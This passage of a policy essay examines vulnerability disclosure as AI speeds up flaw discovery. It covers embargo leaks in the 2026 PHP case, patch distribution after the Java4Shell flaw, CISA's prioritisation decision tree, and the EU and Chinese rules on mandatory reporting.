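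The tests on cohttp and React are the most relevant to choosing an embargo. They suggest that a maintainer should consider a flaw public once the fix is published, even if the advisory comes later. Silvanovich likewise calls it a reasonable, though imperfect, assumption that no time passes between patch and attack.

### The PHP embargo

The two PHP flaws that led to emergency fixes in October 2026 show how many ways a secret can get out. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had found both flaws using different AI models. Auditors had already noticed one of them in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) explains that work on it stalled repeatedly because PHP's developers couldn't agree on a safe fix and didn't know of a way to run code using the flaw.

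PHP planned to release the fixes on Thursday 22 October. Then a forum user who hadn't heard about the embargo posted about the flaws. PHP moved the release to Wednesday, but the leaks continued. Silcock recounts that the PHP Foundation blamed Calif for a video showing the attack, and blamed Chainguard, which supplies secured software packages, for publishing fixes six hours early. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), a developer published the final code changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep.

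Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified releasing the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thinks those reports are unconvincing. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the official release. If so, at least one attacker already knew. Chainguard's customers gained a few hours of protection, but everybody else was probably in more danger, since other attackers could learn about the flaws from the published fixes.

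*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that website owners largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. On 19 November, PHP released patches for seven more critical flaws, and one of the patches corrected an incomplete fix from October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). The developers had known about the flaws since at least August, so haste in the last two days may not have caused the incomplete fix, but a 30-day deadline would leave less time to catch such mistakes.

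### Whether private reports are still special

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, taught new members that they could ignore an ordinary bug report but owed a prompt answer to anyone who reported a security flaw privately. The finder was giving them a rare insight and keeping quiet while they prepared a fix.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Valsorda argues that a stranger's report of a flaw, and the stranger's silence about it, are not worth much now. Maintainers and attackers can run the same models, so a maintainer learns little from the report that a scan wouldn't show, and attackers can find the flaw even if the stranger keeps it secret. Sorting through such reports also takes about as much work as sorting through a model's output. Valsorda would rather spend the time on triage, quick fixes and prevention,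 but he makes an exception for finders whom the maintainers already trust.

The objection that many maintainers can't use the best models for this work is fairly weak. Madhavapeddy (2026) reports in *Security scanning my own code with Scrutineer and local coding models* that at the end of August he still had no access to a frontier model without security restrictions, but a freely available model running on his own computer found plenty of bugs. Valsorda expected open models to catch up within one to three months.

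The PHP case is a better objection. The developers had known about one flaw for two years but lacked proof that an attacker could use it, until Calif and Wiz supplied it. A good finder may also do much of the repair work. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, a release notice, records that Sapphire Livingstone both reported the cohttp flaw and helped to fix it. A maintainer who stopped reading private reports would lose both kinds of help.

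Red Hat, the Linux distributor, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, however fast AI finds and exploits flaws. Someone has to decide what to do when rumours of an attack arrive before the fix is ready, and distributors have to agree on a disclosure date so that none of them exposes the others' users.

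But several of the PHP leaks came from companies that were supposed to be part of the process. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Coordination is therefore most useful when it is reserved for serious flaws that many organisations have to fix together, involves as few people as possible, and lasts days rather than months. For the large number of minor reports from strangers, Valsorda's argument is stronger.

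### What can replace a long embargo

The 90-day limit is still reasonable for flaws that are hard to find and hard to fix. Volunteers in particular may need the time. OCaml's security team, for instance, lists 90 days as its usual embargo. A shorter deadline suits flaws that are easy to find and fix, in products whose owners have staff to fix them, since 60 more days of secrecy would mostly give other people time to find the flaws.

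Some projects now skip the embargo. Linux's developers were already asking finders to treat AI-discovered flaws as public. In late November, they rewrote their reporting guide for version 7.4, with 14 patches according to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4*. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explains that they skip the embargo because AI finds the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix. Maintainers can also drop a report if the finder doesn't answer their questions within seven days.

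Fixing in public lets more developers check the patch and prevents some duplicate reports. Under the rule, the use of AI counts as a sign that others will soon find the flaw, which is sensible on average. But that assumption could be a harmful mistake for a serious flaw that took an expert weeks to find with an AI tool.

Maintainers can also release small updates continuously to shorten the time between a public fix and a version users can install. Google does this with its Chrome browser, and Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, is moving to a two-week update cycle. Madhavapeddy points out that this is much harder for projects like OCaml, which don't control the computers that run their software.

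A finder who wants to reveal as little as possible can publish a cryptographic commitment, as Anthropic does with the hashes in its public ledger. The finder combines the report *m* with a long random number *r* and publishes the hash *c* = H(*m*, *r*). Nobody can practically recover the report from *c*, and *r* prevents people from testing guesses about it. When the finder publishes *m* and *r*, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches *c*.

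A commitment gives attackers no hint, but until the finder reveals it, users learn nothing and the maintainer is under no pressure. Project Zero's early notices inform users and put pressure on the maintainer because they name the product and the deadline. Project Zero argues that these notices don't help attackers, since all complex software has flaws. That is convincing for an operating system with millions of lines of code, but less so for a small library, where the name alone narrows the search to a few files.

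In a 2024 experiment that Madhavapeddy cites, an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 flaws with their public descriptions and 7% without them. Today's models need less help, but the gap suggests that early notices about small projects should reveal very little.

The last option is to warn users and give them a workaround before a fix is ready. The Varnish Project, which develops a program that speeds up websites, did this during its first major security incident. In *Yah! A security issue*, the project explains that even a one-line fix takes at least several days to get into operating systems, while users could change a setting at once.

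A workaround can make users believe they are safe when they aren't. tedu (2016) complained about an earlier warning that told people to edit a configuration file, which did nothing on systems that used a different file. Meanwhile, attackers had enough information to start work. The workaround for Copy Fail also didn't protect users against Dirty Frag a week later. A useful warning therefore includes a way for users to check that the workaround is active.

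### A cloud service, a volunteer library and a hospital device

No single number of days suits all software, because the people who run it differ so much in how quickly they can act.

| Option | Cloud service | Volunteer library | Hospital device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 90 days | Too long for most flaws | Reasonable for difficult flaws | May be too short for a tested fix |
| 30-day deadline | Realistic | Realistic if the finder supplies a good patch | Likely to expect too much of hospitals |
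| Fix in the open | Rarely possible, as the code is usually private | Good for minor flaws | Risky while devices still run the old code |
| Release continuously | Works very well | Helps users who update quickly | Difficult, as each update needs testing |
| Publish a commitment | Adds little | Useful while a fix is in progress | Gives hospitals nothing to act on |
| Workaround first | The operator can apply it for everyone | Good if users can check it | Often the best immediate protection |

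A cloud service has one operator, who can fix every copy at once without showing attackers the patch, so there is little reason to give such a company 90 days. The online shop that Anand tested had full control of its own code, yet the flaw was still there six weeks after the first report. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has fixed a service, so the finder should repeat the test where the law and the operator allow it.

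Deadlines are harder to set for projects run by volunteers. Willison (2026) writes that the maintainer of rclone, a free tool for copying files to cloud storage, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention, and a shorter deadline doesn't give a volunteer more time to deal with them.

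Such a project could fix minor flaws in public and keep serious ones private until it has a tested patch, then publish the patch and the new release together. For cohttp, this would have avoided the eight days when anyone could read the fix but users had no release to install. However, fewer people would check the patch before it was published. CVE numbers can also arrive late. rclone's maintainer now waits three to four weeks for one, up from two or three days, so attackers can study the fix before users' scanning tools can recognise the flaw.

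Hospital devices, such as infusion pumps, are the strongest case for keeping a flaw secret longer. The manufacturer has to make sure a fix doesn't interfere with treatment, and the hospital may have to take the device out of use to install the fix. Project Zero acknowledges that old designs and processes can make quick fixes very difficult for hardware makers, but it still holds them to its deadlines and thinks the pressure has led them to invest more in security.

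For these devices, the finder could have the warning go out before the technical details. Within days, the manufacturer would tell hospitals how to reduce the danger, for example by disconnecting the device from the wider network. The finder would withhold the details until hospitals have had a realistic chance to update, but would set a final date for publishing them so that the manufacturer can't delay forever.

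That arrangement fails if the flaw is in an open-source library inside the device. The library's maintainers may publish a fix within days without knowing the device exists, and attackers can then study the fix. The manufacturer needs an accurate list of the libraries in each product and a workaround that hospitals can apply the same day.

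## Getting fixes to everyone who runs the software

A patch protects only the machines where it is installed. Under Norm 13(j), states should share information on available remedies, and that information passes through several organisations before it reaches a hospital or a tax office. Because of AI, each of these organisations now has to handle more work in less time.

On 17 November 2026, Calif, the security company that had also found the PHP flaws, published a flaw in Java, a programming language used in much business software. An attacker could use the flaw to take over a server without a password. Otto (2026) reports in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that a Calif researcher found it in about an hour with OpenAI's Codex, and that the company estimates 90% of Fortune 500 companies run the affected software. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java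 bug* that building the first working attack took two more hours, and that the AI use cost less than 200 dollars in total.

### From the Java advisory to the server room

| Stage | Who is responsible | What happened with the Java flaw | What goes wrong at high volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Maintainer | Oracle released the fix on 17 November, the day it published an update for 652 flaws | The urgent fix is hard to spot |
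| CVE record | The CVE programme and the databases that build on it | Calif rated the flaw 9.2 out of 10 and Oracle rated it 8.1 | Records arrive late or lack details |
| National alert | A government agency | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued one the same night | Readers stop acting on alerts |
| Distribution | Companies that build the software into their own products | Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on fixes two days later | Fixes wait for a release or miss it |
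| Choice | Operator | Operators had to find every copy of Java they ran | Staff can't assess every flaw |
| Installation | Operator or its supplier | Each affected system needed an update | Staff skip tests, or fall behind |

The first three stages took less than a day, but distribution was slower because many products contain their own copy of Java. CISA told organisations to look for those copies, starting with internet-facing systems. On 19 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that attackers were trying to use the flaw, though nobody had confirmed a successful attack. Some operators therefore knew they were in danger but had no fix to install.

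Several things made the danger less immediate. *Critical Java vulnerability could help hackers compromise many popular applications* (Geller, 2026) reports that researchers didn't expect exploitation to be easy. Calif explained that each target needs its own attack, and it withheld the details for individual products. Its demonstrations used default test installations, according to *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026), so real systems may behave differently. But AI agents built most of Calif's attacks almost unaided, so the need to tailor each one probably won't slow attackers for long.

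The difference between the two severity scores could affect how fast people act. Scores above 9 count as critical, while Oracle's 8.1 counts as high. ComplianceHub (2026), a website for compliance staff, describes a common company rule of fixing critical flaws within 30 days and high ones within 60. A company with that rule would give itself twice as long if it used Oracle's score.

### Databases that can't keep up

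A CVE record often starts as little more than a number and a short description. For years, the US standards agency NIST added a severity score and a list of affected products to every record in its National Vulnerability Database. NIST calls this enrichment. Scanning tools can compare the product list with the software an organisation runs.

On 15 April, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It had enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were still rising. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day (quoted in *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

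NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used and to flaws in software that the US federal government uses or has defined as critical. It still lists the rest but doesn't schedule them for enrichment, and it moved its backlog from before March 2026 into the same category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has provided one.

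With more than 100,000 CVEs by mid-November, NIST could enrich at most about four in ten of the year's flaws at its 2025 pace, so it had to choose which ones to enrich. Its choice is reasonable for Washington but less so for everyone else. If a program is popular in Kenya but no US agency uses it, its flaws may never get a product list. A scanner that depends on the list would then find nothing, and its user could easily assume the program was safe. Companies such as VulnCheck sell fuller data to those who can pay.

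The CVE programme has a different weakness, its dependence on US government money. MITRE runs it under a contract with CISA, and in April 2025 that contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it by 11 months. The programme was still issuing numbers in November 2026, when the Java flaw received one, but the episode showed how easily one country's budget decision could disrupt a service the whole world uses.

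The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. If the US systems failed, the database would help only partly, because it takes much of its information from CVE records. A complete replacement would also need the many companies and projects that assign CVE numbers, and would have to link its own numbers to the existing ones.

Volume can also cause mundane problems. CVE numbers have now reached six digits through ordinary numbering, and *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) advises readers to check that their tools can handle the longer numbers.

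### Fixes that wait for a release or miss it

Most people who run Linux get their fixes from a distributor. Canonical's new two-week cycle for Ubuntu should make those fixes more regular, but a fix that just misses a release still waits almost two weeks, and attacks can begin sooner. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

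Canonical therefore plans to offer a safe workaround where it can find one, and promises to tell users where none exists. It aims to get users into a safer state within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure, according to its announcement, quoted by Slashdot. For the most urgent flaws, those two days will probably matter more than the length of the release cycle.

Some fixes never reach a release. Projects usually write a fix in the main version of their code, where new development happens, and then have to copy it into the older versions that people run, a step developers call backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, describes scanning public projects for security fixes missing from the latest release. The results were "in the thousands".

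Nisimi found that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw, and often put the advisory's number in the change description. They missed the release because backporting is largely manual. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, and small teams tend to neglect the automation that would help. Some projects have a label for changes that need backporting but never use it.

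Nisimi's total is rough, and some results may be mistakes or concern unsupported versions. The problem is still serious because attackers can use the public fix to locate the flaw, while users who have carefully installed the latest release believe they are safe. A fix that exists only in the development code is hardly an "available" remedy for a hospital. Maintainers could prevent many of these gaps by keeping each security report open until every supported version contains the fix, which a simple automatic check could enforce.

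### Choosing what to patch first

An operator with thousands of unpatched flaws has three main aids for deciding which to patch first. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list contains flaws that attackers have used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), maintained by FIRST, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. A decision tree turns a few facts about a flaw and the affected machine into a deadline for patching.

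On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered US civilian agencies to use such a decision tree. It has four questions. Is the flaw on the KEV list? Can strangers reach the machine over the internet? Can attackers automate every step of the attack, from finding targets to breaking in? Would they gain partial or total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers.

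Suppose a hospital checks its systems on 17 November and finds the unpatched flaws below. The first is in Citrix NetScaler, which lets staff log in from outside, and the second is a 2015 flaw in a standard Linux component. The Java flaw appears twice because the hospital runs Java on two machines. The last entry is an invented minor flaw.

| Flaw and machine | On KEV list? | Reachable from the internet? | Can be automated? | Control gained | Deadline | Deadline if attackers could automate it |
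|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetScaler login gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | Same |
| 2015 Linux flaw, internal server | Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in |
| Java, public login server | No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days |
| Java, internal server | No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| Minor flaw, public website | No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |

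The hospital can reasonably answer "no" when asked whether attacks on the Java flaw can be automated, because each target needs its own attack, though that answer may change. Ranking by severity score alone would put the Java flaw (9.2) ahead of the NetScaler flaw (8.8), even though attackers were already breaking in through NetScaler. The decision tree puts NetScaler first. It also gives the Java flaw a much later deadline on the internal server than on the exposed one, because strangers can't reach the internal server directly.

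Inside Privacy, a legal blog, explains that taking a system off the internet can extend its patching deadline. If the hospital disconnected its public Java server, it could wait for the next major upgrade instead of patching within 14 days. But adding the flaw to the KEV list would cut the public server's deadline to three days.

EPSS helps rank flaws that are not on the KEV list. If 200 flaws each have a 0.1% chance of being exploited, attackers will exploit 0.2 of them on average. For a single flaw with a 40% chance, the average is 0.4. If an attack through any of these flaws would do the same harm, patching the single flaw removes twice as much risk as patching the other 200. But the scores are forecasts based largely on past attacks, so they could be too low if attacks have recently become much easier to build.

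The KEV list has the opposite weakness, because a flaw gets on it only after attackers have used it. Citrix patched the NetScaler flaw on 30 June and described its effect as instability. On 14 August, the security company watchTowr showed that attackers could use it to run their own code, and attacks soon followed. CISA added the flaw to the list on 26 August. ComplianceHub points out that everyone who had patched in early July was protected. An operator who waited for the list would have started patching 57 days after the fix came out.

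The tree makes the workload look manageable. When CISA tried it at one large agency, only 1% of cases needed a fix within three days and over 60% could wait for the next major upgrade, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). CISA publishes its answers to every question in the tree except the one about internet access, which only the operator can answer.

Organisations often don't install fixes promptly, even when they know which ones are urgent. Tenable, which sells vulnerability-scanning tools, cites figures from Verizon showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. US agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, has set the same date for its providers. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the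 timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no patch.

### Whether most flaws will stay unused

All this sorting depends on attackers using only a small share of flaws, which so far they do. Rosendahl, of Cisco's security research group Talos, compared the first three quarters of 2026 with the same period of 2025. The number of CVEs grew by 105%, but KEV entries grew by only 37%, so exploited flaws fell by about a third relative to published ones. Dontje (2026), also of Talos, reports in *There's only so much code* that attackers exploited only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September advisories.

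These figures are reassuring but probably a little too low. Somebody has to notice an attack before CISA can list the flaw, and flaws published in September had only a few weeks to attract attackers. About a third of the flaws on the KEV list in Rosendahl's count date from 2025 or earlier, which suggests some of this year's flaws will be added later. The CVE total has also grown partly because of changes in how people record flaws, which lowers the exploited share without making anyone safer.

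The more important question is whether attackers ignored the other flaws because they were useless or because building an attack took too much work. Many of them are useless, since they need an unlikely setup or only crash a program that restarts itself. Attackers also have limits besides the work of building an attack. A ransomware gang still has to move through the victim's network and negotiate payment, and it needs only one way in. Old flaws still work well enough that many gangs have little reason to try new ones. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. However, investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI.

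But cost must explain some of why attackers exploit so few flaws. An attack that took an expert a month was worthwhile only against a very common product or a very valuable target. If it takes three hours and 200 dollars, less common software becomes worth attacking too. Google's count of 141 exploited flaws in eight months is about 0.2% of the year's CVEs. If attackers exploited 1% of 100,000 flaws, that would be 1,000 a year, or about 19 a week. Most flaws would still be unused, but many operators would struggle with that many emergencies, even though each operator runs only some of the affected products.

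If AI agents could reliably tailor an attack to each target, some answers in CISA's tree would also change, as the last column of the hospital's table shows. The cases that can wait for the next upgrade all have "no" as the answer to the automation question. That answer would become "yes", and all of them would need a fix within 60 days. An agency that had planned to defer 60% of its cases could no longer defer any. CISA should therefore review its answers on automation regularly, since they may become outdated within months.

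### When patches cause outages

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that rushed patching caused them.

Only one of the five outages has good evidence linking it to a patch. The US Director of National Intelligence attributed the disruption of the NSA's internal network to a software patch, according to a headline in the news site The Record. For the other four, the suggested link rests mainly on timing. Large organisations have outages for many reasons, and in a month with more than a thousand Microsoft fixes, almost any outage will come soon after a patch. It would be wrong to treat all five as proof that patching has become too fast.

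Patching quickly still risks an outage, and an operator can estimate whether that risk justifies waiting to test. In a hypothetical example, a break-in would cost a hospital 5 million dollars and a bad patch would cause an outage costing 500,000 dollars. A week of testing cuts the chance of a bad patch from 4% to 1%, which saves 15,000 dollars on average. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of breaking in on each day of the delay, waiting a week costs an average of 35,000 dollars, so the hospital should patch at once. If the daily chance is 0.01%, waiting costs only 3,500 dollars and the test is worth doing. Because the better choice depends on the likelihood of an attack, it would be a mistake to have a fixed rule to patch everything immediately or to test everything for a week.

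Most operators can install a patch on a few machines first, watch them for some hours and then patch the rest, as long as they can undo the change. This works well for a bank with thousands of similar servers, but it is much less useful for a clinic with only one server, which has no other machine to try the patch on.

### Who doesn't get the fix

Some equipment can't be patched, sometimes because its maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting the model. ComplianceHub describes devices with a 20-year service life that keep their original software, and network appliances whose owners assume the vendor handles updates. For such equipment, CISA's "next major upgrade" may never come. The remaining remedies are to separate it from other systems, limit who can reach it, or replace it.

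Other machines could be patched, but nobody remembers they exist. Of the seven flaws CISA added to the KEV list on 25 and 26 August, five date from 2022 or earlier, including two from 2015. Fixes for these older flaws had been available for years. ComplianceHub blames missing inventories, which seems right, since an alert can't help owners who don't know they have the affected software. The Java flaw caused the same problem where copies of the affected software were inside other products.

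A national response team turns an advisory into advice for local conditions, phones the power company and finds out which ministries run the affected software. In a state without such a team, people can still read a CISA alert on a public website, but nobody has the job of reading it promptly. These states fall further behind as the number of alerts rises, because picking out the ones that matter takes local knowledge.

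Early warning also reaches some countries long before others. Microsoft gives selected security companies, including Talos, advance information about the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, so that the companies can have detection tools ready on the day of the patch. Their customers benefit wherever they are, but a government that can't afford their products has to wait. Access to the strongest flaw-finding models, through programmes such as Glasswing, is similarly selective. A country with no member in such a programme still gets a safer Windows or Firefox, because the makers fix those for everyone, but it gets no such help with the locally written software that runs its tax office or land registry.

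Telling more organisations about unfixed flaws would make leaks like those in the PHP case more likely. Sending the details of every unfixed flaw to nearly 200 governments would probably be a mistake, both because the details could leak and because some governments would want to use the flaws.

### What sharing remedies would ask of richer states

Read narrowly, the norm covers only sharing information, and a state that posts free advisories in English arguably meets it. Most of the useful help that richer states could add would cost little. For example, a small state can use CISA's published answers and has to work out only which of its own machines face the internet. Other rich states could divide up the records that NIST no longer enriches, starting with software that is common in poorer countries but rare in US agencies. They could also share the cost of the CVE programme, so that a lapsed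 US contract couldn't stop it.

Richer states could also share a workaround with every alert, along with a way to check that it is working, and prepare translations during the embargo. People who already know about the flaw would do the translating, so nobody else would need to be told early. For the most serious flaws, richer states could pay for staff at a regional response team to take calls from neighbouring states without their own team.

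Old equipment is the expensive part of getting fixes to everyone. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official. Hathaway warns about unsupported systems and calls for governments and companies to coordinate large-scale patching, nationally and internationally. Coordination would help where a patch exists, but a hospital with an unsupported scanner needs money for a new one or an engineer to isolate the old one safely. Norm 13(j) includes no expectation that states provide either.

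## Reporting flaws to governments under the law

Under Norm 13(j), states should encourage reporting, but the European Union and China have made some of it compulsory, with deadlines of hours or days. In the EU, manufacturers must tell the authorities about a flaw in their products once attackers are exploiting it, while in China they must tell a ministry about every flaw in their products within two days. This difference matters more now that an AI system can find hundreds of flaws at once, rather than the few a month that a company used to find.

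### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the act's reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026. The duty also covers products on the market before then, according to *Policy Pulse*.

Article 14, which Springlex's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) reproduces, requires a manufacturer to report "any actively exploited vulnerability" in its product. After becoming aware of the vulnerability, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available. The Act does not specify how many days the manufacturer has to produce the fix, so the final report may come months later.

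Each report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, usually the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that this team passes the report to its counterparts in every other member state where the product is available. If the product is sold throughout the EU, 27 national teams and ENISA will know about the flaw, often before a fix exists.

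Whether a manufacturer must report a flaw depends on what counts as active exploitation. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines it as known, current exploitation by a malicious actor. *Actively exploited vulnerability*, an online guide to the term, describes an attacker using the flaw to breach the security of users or other people. On that reading, failed attempts may not count. Two days after Oracle fixed the Java flaw in November, attackers were trying to use it, but nobody had confirmed a successful break-in. A manufacturer that saw similar attempts before it had a fix could argue that it had nothing to report yet, even though a warning would be most useful then.

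*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), a legal analysis of the Act, compares the EU's term with "known exploited", the term the US agency CISA uses for the flaws on its list. For an operator, the main practical difference is that CISA's list is public, while the EU reports are confidential.

The EU's reporting platform opened on the day the duty began, but its first version is basic. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that companies have to type each notification into a web form because the platform can't yet accept reports directly from their software. A company that picks the wrong country's team may have to file again. The platform doesn't yet take voluntary reports. The duty won't apply to open-source stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects, until December 2027. These early practical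 problems don't show whether the reports are helping anyone.

### A mediator under the NIS2 directive

The Cyber Resilience Act puts its reporting duty on manufacturers. For everyone else who finds a flaw, the main EU provision is Article 12 of the NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on the security of important services. The article requires each member state to choose a national response team as its coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The team acts as a trusted intermediary. It can find the right contact at a company, help negotiate a publication date and handle flaws that affect several products. It must also accept anonymous reports.

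Finders don't have to use this service. It comes close to meeting norm 13(j), since it makes reporting easier without forcing anyone to hand a flaw to the state. Its weakness is capacity, because a team that can mediate a few disputes a week can't handle a thousand AI findings.

Japan has run a central reporting system for much longer. *情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会* (2026), published by IPA, the Japanese government's IT promotion agency, counts 19,859 vulnerability reports about software and websites from July 2004 through 2025. That averages about 77 a month, so 300 findings from a single AI scan would equal almost four months of reports.

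### China's 2021 rules

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) describes the duties they impose. Companies that provide hardware or software must check a suspected flaw immediately, fix it promptly and report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). They must also warn users and the makers of any affected component. A company that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has severe consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly 7,000 to 70,000 dollars.

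Paganini (2021) quotes the rule's deadline as "within 2 days" in *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations*, though it is often described as 48 hours.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about who else has to report. Duan and Xie write that the rules only encourage outside finders to report their discoveries. Paganini writes that researchers must report too, and according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, network operators must also report within two days. Cary and Del Rosso think companies must also report flaws in products they only use (*Sleight of hand*, 2023). They note that Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud in 2021 after the company failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library that Alibaba doesn't make.

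Duan and Xie's reading probably fits the text best, because the two-day deadline appears among the duties of product providers. But after the Alibaba case, a cautious Chinese company would report any flaw it found.

The rules also bar finders from publishing a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they first assess it with the maker and go through the authorities. Finders can't give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation except the maker, so a researcher in Shanghai can report a Windows flaw to Microsoft but can't ask CERT/CC in Pittsburgh to coordinate the response. Interface's guidance on the norm advises governments not to prohibit reporting, and this restriction comes close to a prohibition when a flaw affects many companies.

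### Three hundred flaws under both laws

Suppose a German manufacturer sells a product throughout the EU and in China. At nine on Monday morning, it learns that its AI system has found 300 real flaws in the product. The company also has evidence that attackers have broken into customers' systems through two of them. None of the 300 has a fix.

| Deadline | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:00 | Early warning about the two exploited flaws | Nothing due |
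| Wednesday | Nothing due | Filing for all 300 flaws |
| Thursday, 9:00 | Fuller notification about the two | Nothing further due |
| 14 days after a remedy | Final report on the two | Nothing further due |

By Thursday, ENISA and up to 27 national teams know about the two exploited flaws. The Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, though it needn't give them every technical detail. The law doesn't require the manufacturer to tell any European authority about the other 298.

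In China, MIIT knows about all 300. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the rules require it to share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC gives a further group of partner organisations access to its own database.

The example assumes that the company has already confirmed the flaws. If the AI system had produced 300 candidate flaws and each took half an hour to check, the work would take ten engineers nearly two working days. A company worried about the deadline would probably file everything and check later, so the ministry would receive many false reports along with the real ones.

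The EU duty has a different weakness. It depends on the company knowing that attackers are using a flaw, which an AI system can't determine from the code alone. The company has to look for evidence of attacks in customers' records or hear about them from a security firm. If it learns next month that attackers have used a third flaw, a new 24-hour period begins. A manufacturer that never looks for attacks will have fewer to report, so the duty gives manufacturers a reason not to look.

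Suppose a researcher in California found the flaws and told the manufacturer privately. The same deadlines would start once the company knew. Even if the researcher planned to keep the flaws secret for 90 days, the Chinese ministry would have all 300 within two days. Anyone who reports a flaw to a company that sells in China can expect this, and a longer embargo doesn't prevent it.

### What central reporting can do

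The best argument for telling governments about exploited flaws is that at least one attacker already knows about them, so secrecy no longer protects users from that attacker. A national response team can warn hospitals to disconnect a device or look for signs of a break-in while the manufacturer works on a patch. The Commission makes a similar argument in the preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), which sets rules for delaying reports, saying that it wants response teams to see what is happening in their territory and reduce the danger.

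Central reporting also helps smaller countries. Without it, a manufacturer might notify the authorities in Germany and France but forget those in Malta. Under the Act, the manufacturer files one report, and Malta's team receives it if the product is sold there.

The EU's system should handle AI-driven discovery for now, because its workload depends on how many flaws attackers exploit. Google's count of 141 exploited flaws is about 18 a month worldwide, which is manageable even if people type the reports into a web form. China's ministry has a much harder job, because it receives more reports whenever AI scanning improves.

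### A collection of unfixed flaws

The strongest objection is that the authorities end up with a collection of unfixed flaws that spies and criminals would like to steal. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act, calls the EU's collection "an extraordinary target".

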